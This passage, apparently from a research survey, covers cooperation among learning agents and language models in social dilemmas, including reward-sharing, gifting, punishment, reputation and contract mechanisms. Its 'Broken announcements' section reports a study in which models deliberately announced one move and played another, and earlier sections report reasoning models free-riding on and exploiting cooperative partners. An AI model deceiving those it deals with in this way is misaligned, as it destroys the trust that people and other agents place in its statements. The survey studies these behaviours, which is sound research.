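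Another obstacle is that Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, although the finished agent does not. A developer that trains both sides can supply these rewards, but a competitor is unlikely to share them. COALA-PG and the method of Weis and colleagues avoid this requirement, but neither was tested on language models in these papers. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also studies agents that see only their own rewards. Its agent models the opponent's behaviour to decide whether to keep cooperating.

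Results are mixed in more complex games. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes agents that try to influence what others believe about them. The method could improve behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in hidden-role games its success depended heavily on how accurately the agents estimated future rewards and on the size of the learning signal.

Influencing partners' learning is harder in larger groups, because an agent's effect on each partner is smaller and harder to detect. In a donation game with ten agents, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compared two methods of influencing partners' learning, one of them LOLA, with agents that learned to assess reputations from gossip and their own experience. The agents that assessed reputations did significantly better than both, and removing either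 source of information reduced cooperation.

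## Learning agents rewarded for others' gains or able to give payoff away

The agents in the last section sought only their own reward and conceded to get something in return. A designer can also produce concessions directly, by counting a partner's gains in the agent's reward or by letting agents give payoff to one another. Most research on these methods aims to improve results for the whole group. A designer who wants the highest payoff for their own agent has a harder decision, because an agent rewarded for others' gains no longer tries to maximise its own payoff.

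### Why caring can pay in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave such a designer a reason to do it anyway. Their prosocial agent maximises

(1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's payoff,

so α = 0 is a selfish agent and α = 1/2 weighs both players equally.

Take the earlier stag hunt, with 4 each for hunting together, 0 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to its partner hunting. A selfish agent expects 4*p* from hunting and 3 from foraging, so it hunts if *p* is above 3/4. An agent with α = 1/2 values the four outcomes like this:

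| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Agent forages** | 1.5 | 3 |

The agent expects 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) from hunting and 1.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from foraging, so it hunts if *p* is above 3/8. For any α, the threshold is 3(1 − α)/4.

The lower threshold can raise the agent's own payoff if the partner is learning too. Suppose each agent estimates *p* from experience, and both start as if they had seen the other hunt in seven rounds out of ten. Two selfish agents forage, see each other forage, and never hunt. If one agent instead has α = 1/2, it hunts immediately and gets nothing for three rounds. By then its partner has seen 10 hunts in 13 rounds, or 77 per cent, and starts hunting as well. The prosocial agent has lost 9 points compared with foraging, but it now earns 4 a round instead of 3, so it makes up the loss in nine more rounds.

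The same agent can also fail. If both agents start from five hunts in ten, the prosocial agent hunts alone four times, its estimate drops below 3/8, and it stops hunting. By then it has lost 12 points, and its partner is still foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's α widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. When they trained pairs of learners on a simple stag hunt, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. They also measured the payoff of the agent under the designer's control in several grid games. In one game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait and pick a mature one, which gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped in this game because its waiting made it easy for the other to learn to wait. It helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt anyone who met it alone,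 since even a prosocial agent learned to run away during early random play.

One agent also has less influence in a larger group. With five players on a network, making the central player of a star prosocial greatly improved the odds of joint hunting, but a single prosocial agent had little effect when every player played every other. In a game where the lowest effort determined everyone's result, the five players coordinated poorly even when all were prosocial.

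In the stag hunt, concern for a partner can benefit an agent by making it more willing to risk hunting alone. This does not show that giving up payoff to a partner benefits the agent, because hunting alone is a risk, not a concession.

### The same agent in a prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation dominates in the prisoner's dilemma for a prosocial agent with α = 1/2, which is well above the threshold worked out earlier. A selfish learner soon finds that defecting against this agent yields 5 instead of 3. The prosocial agent then gets 0 in every round, whereas a selfish agent in its place would get 1. More training won't help the prosocial agent, because cooperating already maximizes its reward.

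Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this danger. They add that an agent also does better to be selfish in a stag hunt if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt.

A smaller weight on the partner's payoff is safer. With α below 1/5, the agent always defects in this prisoner's dilemma, so it can't be exploited there. At just under 1/5, it still gets some of the benefit in the stag hunt, where its threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.6. But the safe weight depends on the payoffs, which a designer may not know when sending an agent into an unfamiliar environment.

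*Inequity aversion*, an idea from behavioural economics, protects an agent in another way. An inequity-averse agent loses some reward for each point it is behind its partner and for each point it is ahead. Let β be the penalty per point for being ahead. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, compared with 3 for cooperating, so the agent prefers to cooperate with cooperators if β is above 2/5. It always defects against a defector, because cooperating would give it 0 points and leave it behind. A selfish partner can therefore hold it to 1 point a round but not to 0.

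But the penalty has to be large enough. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested inequity aversion in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where β needs to be above 1/3. With β set to 0.05, the agents did not learn to cooperate.

### When everyone is prosocial

Many studies give every agent the same prosocial reward and report the group's total earnings. Someone who owns all the agents can use that total to judge whether the design works, but a designer with only one agent needs to know what that agent earns, which the total may not reflect.

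*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses an Escape Room game in which five agents choose between a lever and a door. If at least three pull the lever, they lose 1 point each and everyone at the door gets 10. Selfish learners never pull it and earn nothing. Several kinds of prosocial learner reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, which left them worse off than if everybody had been selfish.

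The split was as stark in Clean Up, a larger version of the river-cleaning game described earlier. In the most productive group, each agent valued the others' average payoff as well as its own. The group collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In a group of inequity-averse agents, each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but the total was about 12 per cent lower. A designer who could not predict its agent's role would expect about 306 apples from the first group and 270 from the second, but would run a serious risk of getting none in the first.

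Like Advantage Alignment, prosocial rewards usually require access to the other agents' payoffs during training. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. For example, an agent that has earned 10 points at an open door can infer that another agent standing there has done well. The estimates were good enough to sustain cooperation in all three games they tried, although agents with access to the true rewards produced more in a game about preserving a shared stock of apples. The method still needs the other agents' observations and actions during training. All the agents in a group used the same kind of reward, so the results don't show how one of them would do among selfish learners.

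### What a gift changes

A selfish agent can still have the option of giving payoff away. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added a giving action to Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that stop growing back wherever they pick too many. Agents could also "tag" each other, which removed the target for 25 steps. A gift was worth 1 point, split among the agents within range. In one version the giver lost that point. In two others the gift came out of a separate budget, so the giver lost no points.

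Only gifts deducted from the giver's own reward prevented a long collapse in the apple supply during training. Agents that gave this way reached their best average return nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The main reason was that they learned early to tag their neighbours out of the way, because learning agents try random actions and a random gift lost them a point if anybody was in range. With fewer agents picking, the apples could grow back. Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts slowed the shift to greedy picking, but in all three versions of gifting, agents almost stopped giving by the end.

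Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved why giving disappears in one-shot games. Whatever the others do, an action accompanied by a gift pays less than the same action without it, so no equilibrium contains a gift. Gifts could still influence which equilibrium the learners reached. In the stag hunts that Wang and colleagues used, hunting together paid 2 each, foraging paid 1, and a lone hunter was injured. They trained 1,024 pairs under each condition, with gifts worth 10 points, and counted how many ended up hunting together:

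| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Each agent earns twice as much when the two hunt together as when they forage together, so in this game the pair's success is also each agent's. At the middle level of risk, gifts raised the share from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent with three players and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent with four.

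Wang and colleagues explain the effect as a kind of insurance, in which a gift makes hunting less risky for the partner. This cannot be the whole explanation in a one-shot game, because the partner receives the same gift if it forages, so the gift adds equally to every option and does not change which is best. It seems more likely that the extra actions, which reduce the giver's own reward, changed the course of learning, as they did in Harvest.

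A gift can change what the recipient prefers only if it depends on what the recipient does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, studied players who can commit to an action and to payments that depend on the outcome. The payment needed equals what the recipient would otherwise gain from its best alternative. If Row commits to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, Column would gain 2 points by defecting, so Row has to offer Column 2 points to cooperate. That leaves Row with 1 and Column with 5.

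Row does much better by committing to defect. Column then loses only 1 point by cooperating, so Row can get Column to cooperate by offering 1, or slightly more to break the tie. Row ends up with 4 and Column with 1, the same as Column would get from mutual defection. A selfish agent can therefore have a strong reason to give payoff away, and the result may be as unequal as under extortion. If instead both players promise slightly more than 2 for the other's cooperation, and neither commits to an action, cooperation becomes the better choice for both. The payments cancel out and each gets 3.

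These promises work only if they are binding, because once Column has cooperated, Row can save money by not paying. Naive learners also struggle because their learning rule ignores how a gift today will affect what the partner learns.

### Gifts that follow the partner's conduct

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built the condition into the agent. Their method, LASE, compares how valuable the partner's action was to the agent with the value the agent had expected on average. It then gives the partner a share of the agent's reward equal to

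(value of the partner's action − expected value) / [(*N* − 1) × (best possible value − worst possible value)],

where *N* is the number of players. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where only the present round counts, the formula reduces to giving a cooperator the share 1 − *q* of the agent's payoff and a defector nothing, where *q* is the probability of cooperation the agent expected. If both players cooperate and the agent expected only a 20 per cent chance of its partner cooperating, it gives away 2.4 of its 3 points, which is more than the 2 points its partner could have gained by defecting. If it expected a 90 per cent chance, it gives only 0.3 points, so its partner would have gained more by defecting. Gifts therefore shrink as agents come to expect cooperation, which may be why pairs of LASE agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma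 settled at cooperating about 93 per cent of the time rather than always. Selfish learners in the same game ended up defecting.

Kong and colleagues also used larger games. In a stag hunt for four agents, LASE groups came close to the maximum total of 20. In a game where clearing a snowdrift gives every agent 6 points but takes 4 from the agent that clears it, they came close to the maximum of 120. In the Coin Game and Cleanup, they did much better than selfish learners but worse than agents trained on the group's total reward.

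Most of these results are group totals, but one experiment comes close to the designer's question. Kong and colleagues put a single LASE agent into Cleanup with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean while it and the other two picked apples. When the researchers replaced the LASE agent with one trained on the group's total, the group did about as well, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing. Four selfish learners earned almost nothing. The LASE agent therefore earned more than either a selfish agent or one trained on the group's total did in the same position. This result comes from one game with one set of opponents, and it depends on the selfish learners valuing gifts as they value apples.

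With partners whose behaviour was fixed, LASE gave less to one that only picked apples than to one that always cleaned. This limits exploitation through gifts, but a free rider can still eat apples that another agent's cleaning has made possible.

In DRIVE, a method from Altmann and colleagues, transfers run in both directions. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by that difference. If one player persistently exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma, the adjustment swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperation then yields a higher reward whatever the partner does.

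The transfer grows and shrinks with the payoffs. Altmann and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent version of Harvest. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, while the rescaling disrupted most methods that use fixed payments. However, the researchers measured cooperation and group outcomes, and the method relies on honest reports, since false replies can impose undeserved penalties. If nobody follows the protocol, the agents go back to ordinary selfish learning, so a DRIVE agent whose partner ignores the protocol is no more generous than a selfish one.

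### Fairness through conflicting gradients

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) changes how agents learn from their payoffs instead of changing the payoffs. Each agent calculates two gradients, which are the directions to change its policy to raise its own return and to raise the group's average return. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

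Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The agent's return rises fastest if they move by (1, −1), and the group's rises fastest if they move by (0, 1), so the two changes conflict over the second number. If the agent earns less than the group's average, the rule removes the conflicting part and moves the numbers by (1, 0), which raises the agent's return without lowering the group's.

Kim and Sycara tested this in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where some agents started in better positions, and in a Coin Game where 15 coins in 16 were green. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody earns the same:

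| | Unfair coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish learners** | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| **Agents trained on the group's average** | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| **Inequity-averse agents** | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| **Kim and Sycara's method** | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, the method also matched the average return of agents trained on the group's average. Kim and Sycara reported each agent's own return, but only for groups in which every agent used the same method. Some of the results are discouraging for a single designer. In the coin game, the green agent has to leave some of its own coins to the red one, which makes the outcome fairer but lowers the green agent's return.

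The rule also gives little protection against a selfish partner. If an agent using it plays the one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a permanent defector, cooperating less would raise its own payoff and lower the average, so the gradients of the two payoffs point in exactly opposite directions. Removing the conflicting part leaves no update, and the agent keeps cooperating as often as before.

### Punishment that stops when it fails

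Penalties can also depend on conduct. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict which of a partner's actions would harm the agent most. The agent fines its partner for actions that the network marks as harmful, and more heavily for worse ones. In a public goods game with partial contributions, full defection drew the full fine, contributions of 0.1 and 0.2 drew 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution drew none. Fining also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the agent tracks how often its partner defects and punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced defection.

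In the basic version of that game, five players can each contribute 1 unit, and the pool triples before they share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of their own unit, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider, contributing is better when the fines total more than 0.4, so in theory any individual fine above 0.1 is enough. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully with fines of at least 0.3 at every cost of punishing up to 1.4, but with a fine of 0.2 only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

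In the four-agent stag hunt and snowdrift games that Kong and colleagues had used, groups of adaptive punishers earned totals of 18.96 and 119.6, out of a possible 20 and 120. When an untrained network chose whom to punish, the totals fell to 0.01 and 31.8. Selfish learners that were only given a punishing action did not learn to use it well, and they kept hunting hares and leaving snow for others to clear. When all the agents used the method, punishing every detected defection worked just as well as adaptive punishment, because the agents soon stopped defecting. Adapting helped against fixed defectors, because the agent gradually stopped punishing them and no longer lost payoff by doing so.

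These totals exclude the cost of punishing, and Tang and colleagues do not report what a punisher earned for itself. A rough calculation for the public goods game suggests that punishing can benefit the punisher. The fine and the cost of imposing it are both 0.7, and each extra contribution gives every member of the group 0.6, so a fine that permanently turns a free rider into a contributor repays the punisher in two rounds. But everybody else gets the same 0.6 without paying for the fine, so a selfish agent would still prefer to leave the punishing to others.

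Giving up on unresponsive partners also creates an incentive to be unresponsive. The naive learners in these experiments could not discover this because they responded only to their current fines. An agent that maximised its long-run payoff and understood the rule could keep defecting until the punisher stopped fining it.

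## Language models in repeated dilemmas, with and without reputation

The learning agents in the last two sections learned their strategies from rewards in the game. A language model brings tendencies from its earlier training and gets the rules and the other player's past moves in its prompt, so researchers can test it in a game it has never trained on. The models in this section played as released, unlike those that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate.

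Early models differed widely in how they treated a partner's defections. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again, as a grim-trigger player would, but continuing to defect was also the most profitable reply because the program never retaliated. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Forgiving a random opponent only lost points, because it does not respond to concessions.

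How the game was described also mattered. In an example from *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 played a single-round prisoner's dilemma described as an exchange between friends. It cooperated because it reasoned that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship, although in the standard argument the lack of a later round is the reason to defect.

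### Reasoning models that free-ride

In 2025, two research groups reported that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without such reasoning. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
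|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95 | 16 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 3 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning made a large difference in two of the four families. In the other two, DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude nearly always cooperated with or without it. The strongest evidence that reasoning itself has an effect comes from a test on GPT-4o alone. In a four-player public goods game, it contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time when it first had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning.

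Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on their contributions. But the GPT-4o agents in these groups contributed less and less, and groups with more o1 agents earned less. Exploitative programs in Axelrod's tournaments similarly outscored their opponents while leaving fewer points to share.

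Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose a group with or without sanctions, and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. Each agent would get 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

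Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier version of the experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, contributed 12.6 tokens but earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Without punishment, those contributions would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens, so punishments must have destroyed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round.

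### What the prompt asks for

Neither of these 2025 studies gave the models a goal. Li and Shirado described the options in their prompts and added that it was uncertain which strategies were preferable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any suggestion of what to aim for. Both studies' results therefore describe what the models did by default.

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, instead instructs each model to maximise its own total points. With that instruction, recent models almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. This is evidence that they can work out the selfish answer, but it does not show what they would do without the instruction or if a user told them to be fair.

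GPT-4o took both kinds of test. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma paid 300, 200, 100 and 0 points, and CoopEval's pays 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the incentives are the same apart from scale. GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's game and about half the time in CoopEval's. The goal may not explain the whole difference, because CoopEval also had GPT-4o reason before choosing, which by itself lowers its cooperation.

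A change in the agents' goal can also be mistaken for an effect of the game. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that two of three small models cooperated most when repeated play was combined with rivalry between teams. But the goal was the highest personal score in the repeated-play condition and the highest group and personal score in the combined condition. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of the changed goal.

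Other recent models still cooperate far more than CoopEval would suggest. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, modelled their prompts on experiments with people. When partners changed every round, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and several open models more than 80 per cent. An agent's readiness to concede is thus a property of the model and its instructions together. (Whether games of this kind predict conduct at work is a further question, taken up later.)

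### CoopEval's four mechanisms

CoopEval tests whether changing the game can lead models instructed to act selfishly to cooperate. Its six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every combination and made over 50,000 decisions.

The four dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but a player who names 4 against 5 gets 6, and the same incentive to undercut continues down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return.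 If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each dilemma.

Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with probability δ = 0.8 after each round, so a match lasts five rounds on average. Players can see the last three rounds. With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both deter defection once δ reaches 1/2, so 0.8 is more than high enough for direct reciprocity to sustain cooperation.

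Under *reputation*, the chance of another round is the same, but each player is randomly assigned a new partner every round. Each player can see how its new partner behaved in recent rounds. In a second version, it can also see how that partner's former partners had behaved, how their partners had behaved, and so on.

*Mediation* adds a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting independently earns 1. If the other player defects independently, both choices earn 1. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

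A *contract* sets payments between players based on their actions, and it takes effect only if every player accepts it. If a contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the winning proposal took effect.

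Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium if another round is likely enough, although the simpler form of reputation does so in a weaker sense. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each mechanism. The next table shows the models' payoffs across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

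| Mechanism | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | GPT-4o, −0.132 | GPT-5.2, 0.143 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | GPT-4o, 0.496 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.650 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.321 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.200 | Qwen, 0.399 | – |
| **Reputation, with others' records** | 0.227 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.089 | Qwen, 0.315 | – |
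| **Mediation** | 0.695 | GPT-4o, 0.243 | Gemini with reasoning, 0.868 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | GPT-4o, 0.450 | Gemini without reasoning, 1.138 | 0.999 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o still cooperated often. It scored less than it would have if every model had defected, and the other five gained at its expense.

Contracts probably worked best because, once a good one is in force, cooperating is the best choice in the current round, and an agent does not have to predict how others will respond later. One competent proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

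The average score under contracts was high, but the scores were unequal. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have received if every agent had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A mechanism can therefore make cooperation common and still leave a generous agent with less than its partners.

### Selection among the models

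The last column of the table comes from a test of what would happen if users moved to the models that earned the most. The population began with equal shares of the six models and went through 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

With no mechanism, GPT-4o died out, the others lost the points they had been taking from it, and the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection removed models that handled the mechanism badly, and the average rose to almost 1. Repetition had this effect even though nothing in that version binds an agent to a promise. Conceding to partners that reciprocated earned more than defecting against them, so the cooperative models spread.

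Tewolde and colleagues tested competition only among these six models and ran each combination three times. They left out newcomers built to exploit the survivors, which Stewart and Plotkin's evolutionary models included, and leave these to future work. They could not run the test for reputation, because there an agent's partners change throughout and its score does not break down into separate pairings.

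### Why reputation did poorly

A lack of patience does not explain the poor results for reputation. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma is a donation game in which a player who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 2, with one point added to every payoff. In theory, indirect reciprocity in this game requires δ to be at least 1/2, and CoopEval used 0.8.

The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time on partners that had defected in the previous round, as a punishing strategy should. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so a selfish agent had little reason to give up points for a good record. When the models explained their choices in games with reputation, they often cited uncertainty about other players' intentions and never cited reciprocity.

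Cooperation fell further when models received information about a partner's former partners, although in theory this information helps an observer tell justified refusals from unprovoked ones. Cooperation rose when Tewolde and colleagues shortened the visible history or made another round less likely, even though making another round less likely should have weakened the incentive to cooperate.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can see what they change. A contract states the new incentives, but a model has to interpret a history, and the players had no way to agree on a norm for doing so. Tewolde warns that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so another version of reputation might rank higher.

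### Public gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested such a version and also instructed the agents to pursue their own long-term payoff. The agents played the donation game, and no pair met twice. The prompt described the game as endless, with each round worth 0.99 times the one before it. After each donation or refusal, the recipient published a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding.

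| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **DeepSeek V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

Several differences from CoopEval could explain the better result. The messages contained a judgment as well as a report, so they indicated how the donor deserved to be treated. Only one player acted in each encounter, which made the act easier to judge than a move in a three-player game. The message log was public and was not limited to three rounds, and the agents reflected on what they had learned in a separate step. Each population in the table also ran on a single model, whereas CoopEval's players had to interpret the conduct of five others.

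One of Zhu and colleagues' follow-up tests, which replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, points to the judgment. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even with an agreed meaning, several models did worse than with full messages. This fits Tewolde's suggestion that CoopEval's agents lacked a common norm.

Gossip also gave some protection against exploitation. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as criticism accumulated. The researchers also added pairs of defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders.

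These experiments change the picture of reasoning models as free riders, because most of them began to donate when a good reputation could benefit them. They refused without gossip, and they mostly refused even with gossip when they knew how many rounds there would be, as theory predicts for selfish players. Some chat models kept donating in games with a known end, where they could expect no return. However, the runs were short, with each agent making only four decisions as a donor even though the prompt described an endless game.

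### SODE: who reciprocates, and over what horizon

Agents that reciprocate have to treat partners differently depending on how they behave. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five small open models, three reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-following models. The models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against extortionate and generous strategies that build on Press and Dyson's work.

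The reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The ordinary models cooperated almost equally with both. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated more with extortionate opponents, and it was more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

Jung and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign of healthy reciprocity because people show one. But the way to earn the most against these fixed strategies, whether extortionate or generous, is to cooperate throughout, so a perfect long-run maximiser would have had a gap of zero. The reasoning models did not give in, which left both sides near the payoff for mutual defection.

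The reasoning models also failed to cooperate when cooperating would have earned them a higher score, and the written reasoning of one of them, Qwen3 8B, suggests why. It estimated the probability *p* that its opponent would cooperate, valued cooperating at 3*p* and defecting at 4*p* + 1, and defected because the second is always larger. This calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the agent's move affects *p*, the same omission that keeps naive learners defecting.

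Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for a single round might not bring the highest total. Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 points, and it kept cooperating with generous ones. Llama did not improve. Evidently, Qwen could already reciprocate but had been choosing moves to do well in single rounds rather than to raise its total.

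In another test, the models played one round with a stranger after seeing the stranger's reputation score, from −5 to +5, and a short history. Reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and ordinary models 37 points more often. When the prompt stated that future opponents would see the move, cooperation rose by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among ordinary ones. So even small models can act on a reputation if it comes as one number with an obvious meaning. The models earned no later reward, so the test does not show whether a good score would have gained them more than they gave up by cooperating.

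### Broken announcements

Agents that can talk can also arrange an exchange of concessions by announcing what they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep to such announcements. Groups of five agents, instructed to maximise their own outcome, played six games for ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn, and then chose their actual move, which could differ from the one they had announced.

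GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick all broke their word often in some games and seldom in others. Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 62 per cent and Llama's from 10 to 99 per cent. Where the rates were highest, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements were already in the private plan. (The plan is text that the model wrote, so it may not reveal the actual process behind the choice.)

Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and all of them split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal is always better for the individual, but everyone gets 3 points if all order cheaply and 2 if none do. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00 points each. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99.

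Llama benefited from restraint only when grouped with other Llama agents. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered what they liked. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, and Llama kept conceding without reciprocity even after seeing the results. It did worse still when it spoke last, because it had more false announcements to act on.

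Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. At first both announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round they announced their expensive orders truthfully. The trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 while their earnings stayed at 2.00, so they had learned to predict each other but not to cooperate. In four of the other five games, including the public goods game, the gaps between models were much smaller, at most 0.45 points.

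### Signals of similarity

An agent might also cooperate because it expects its partner to reason as it does. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

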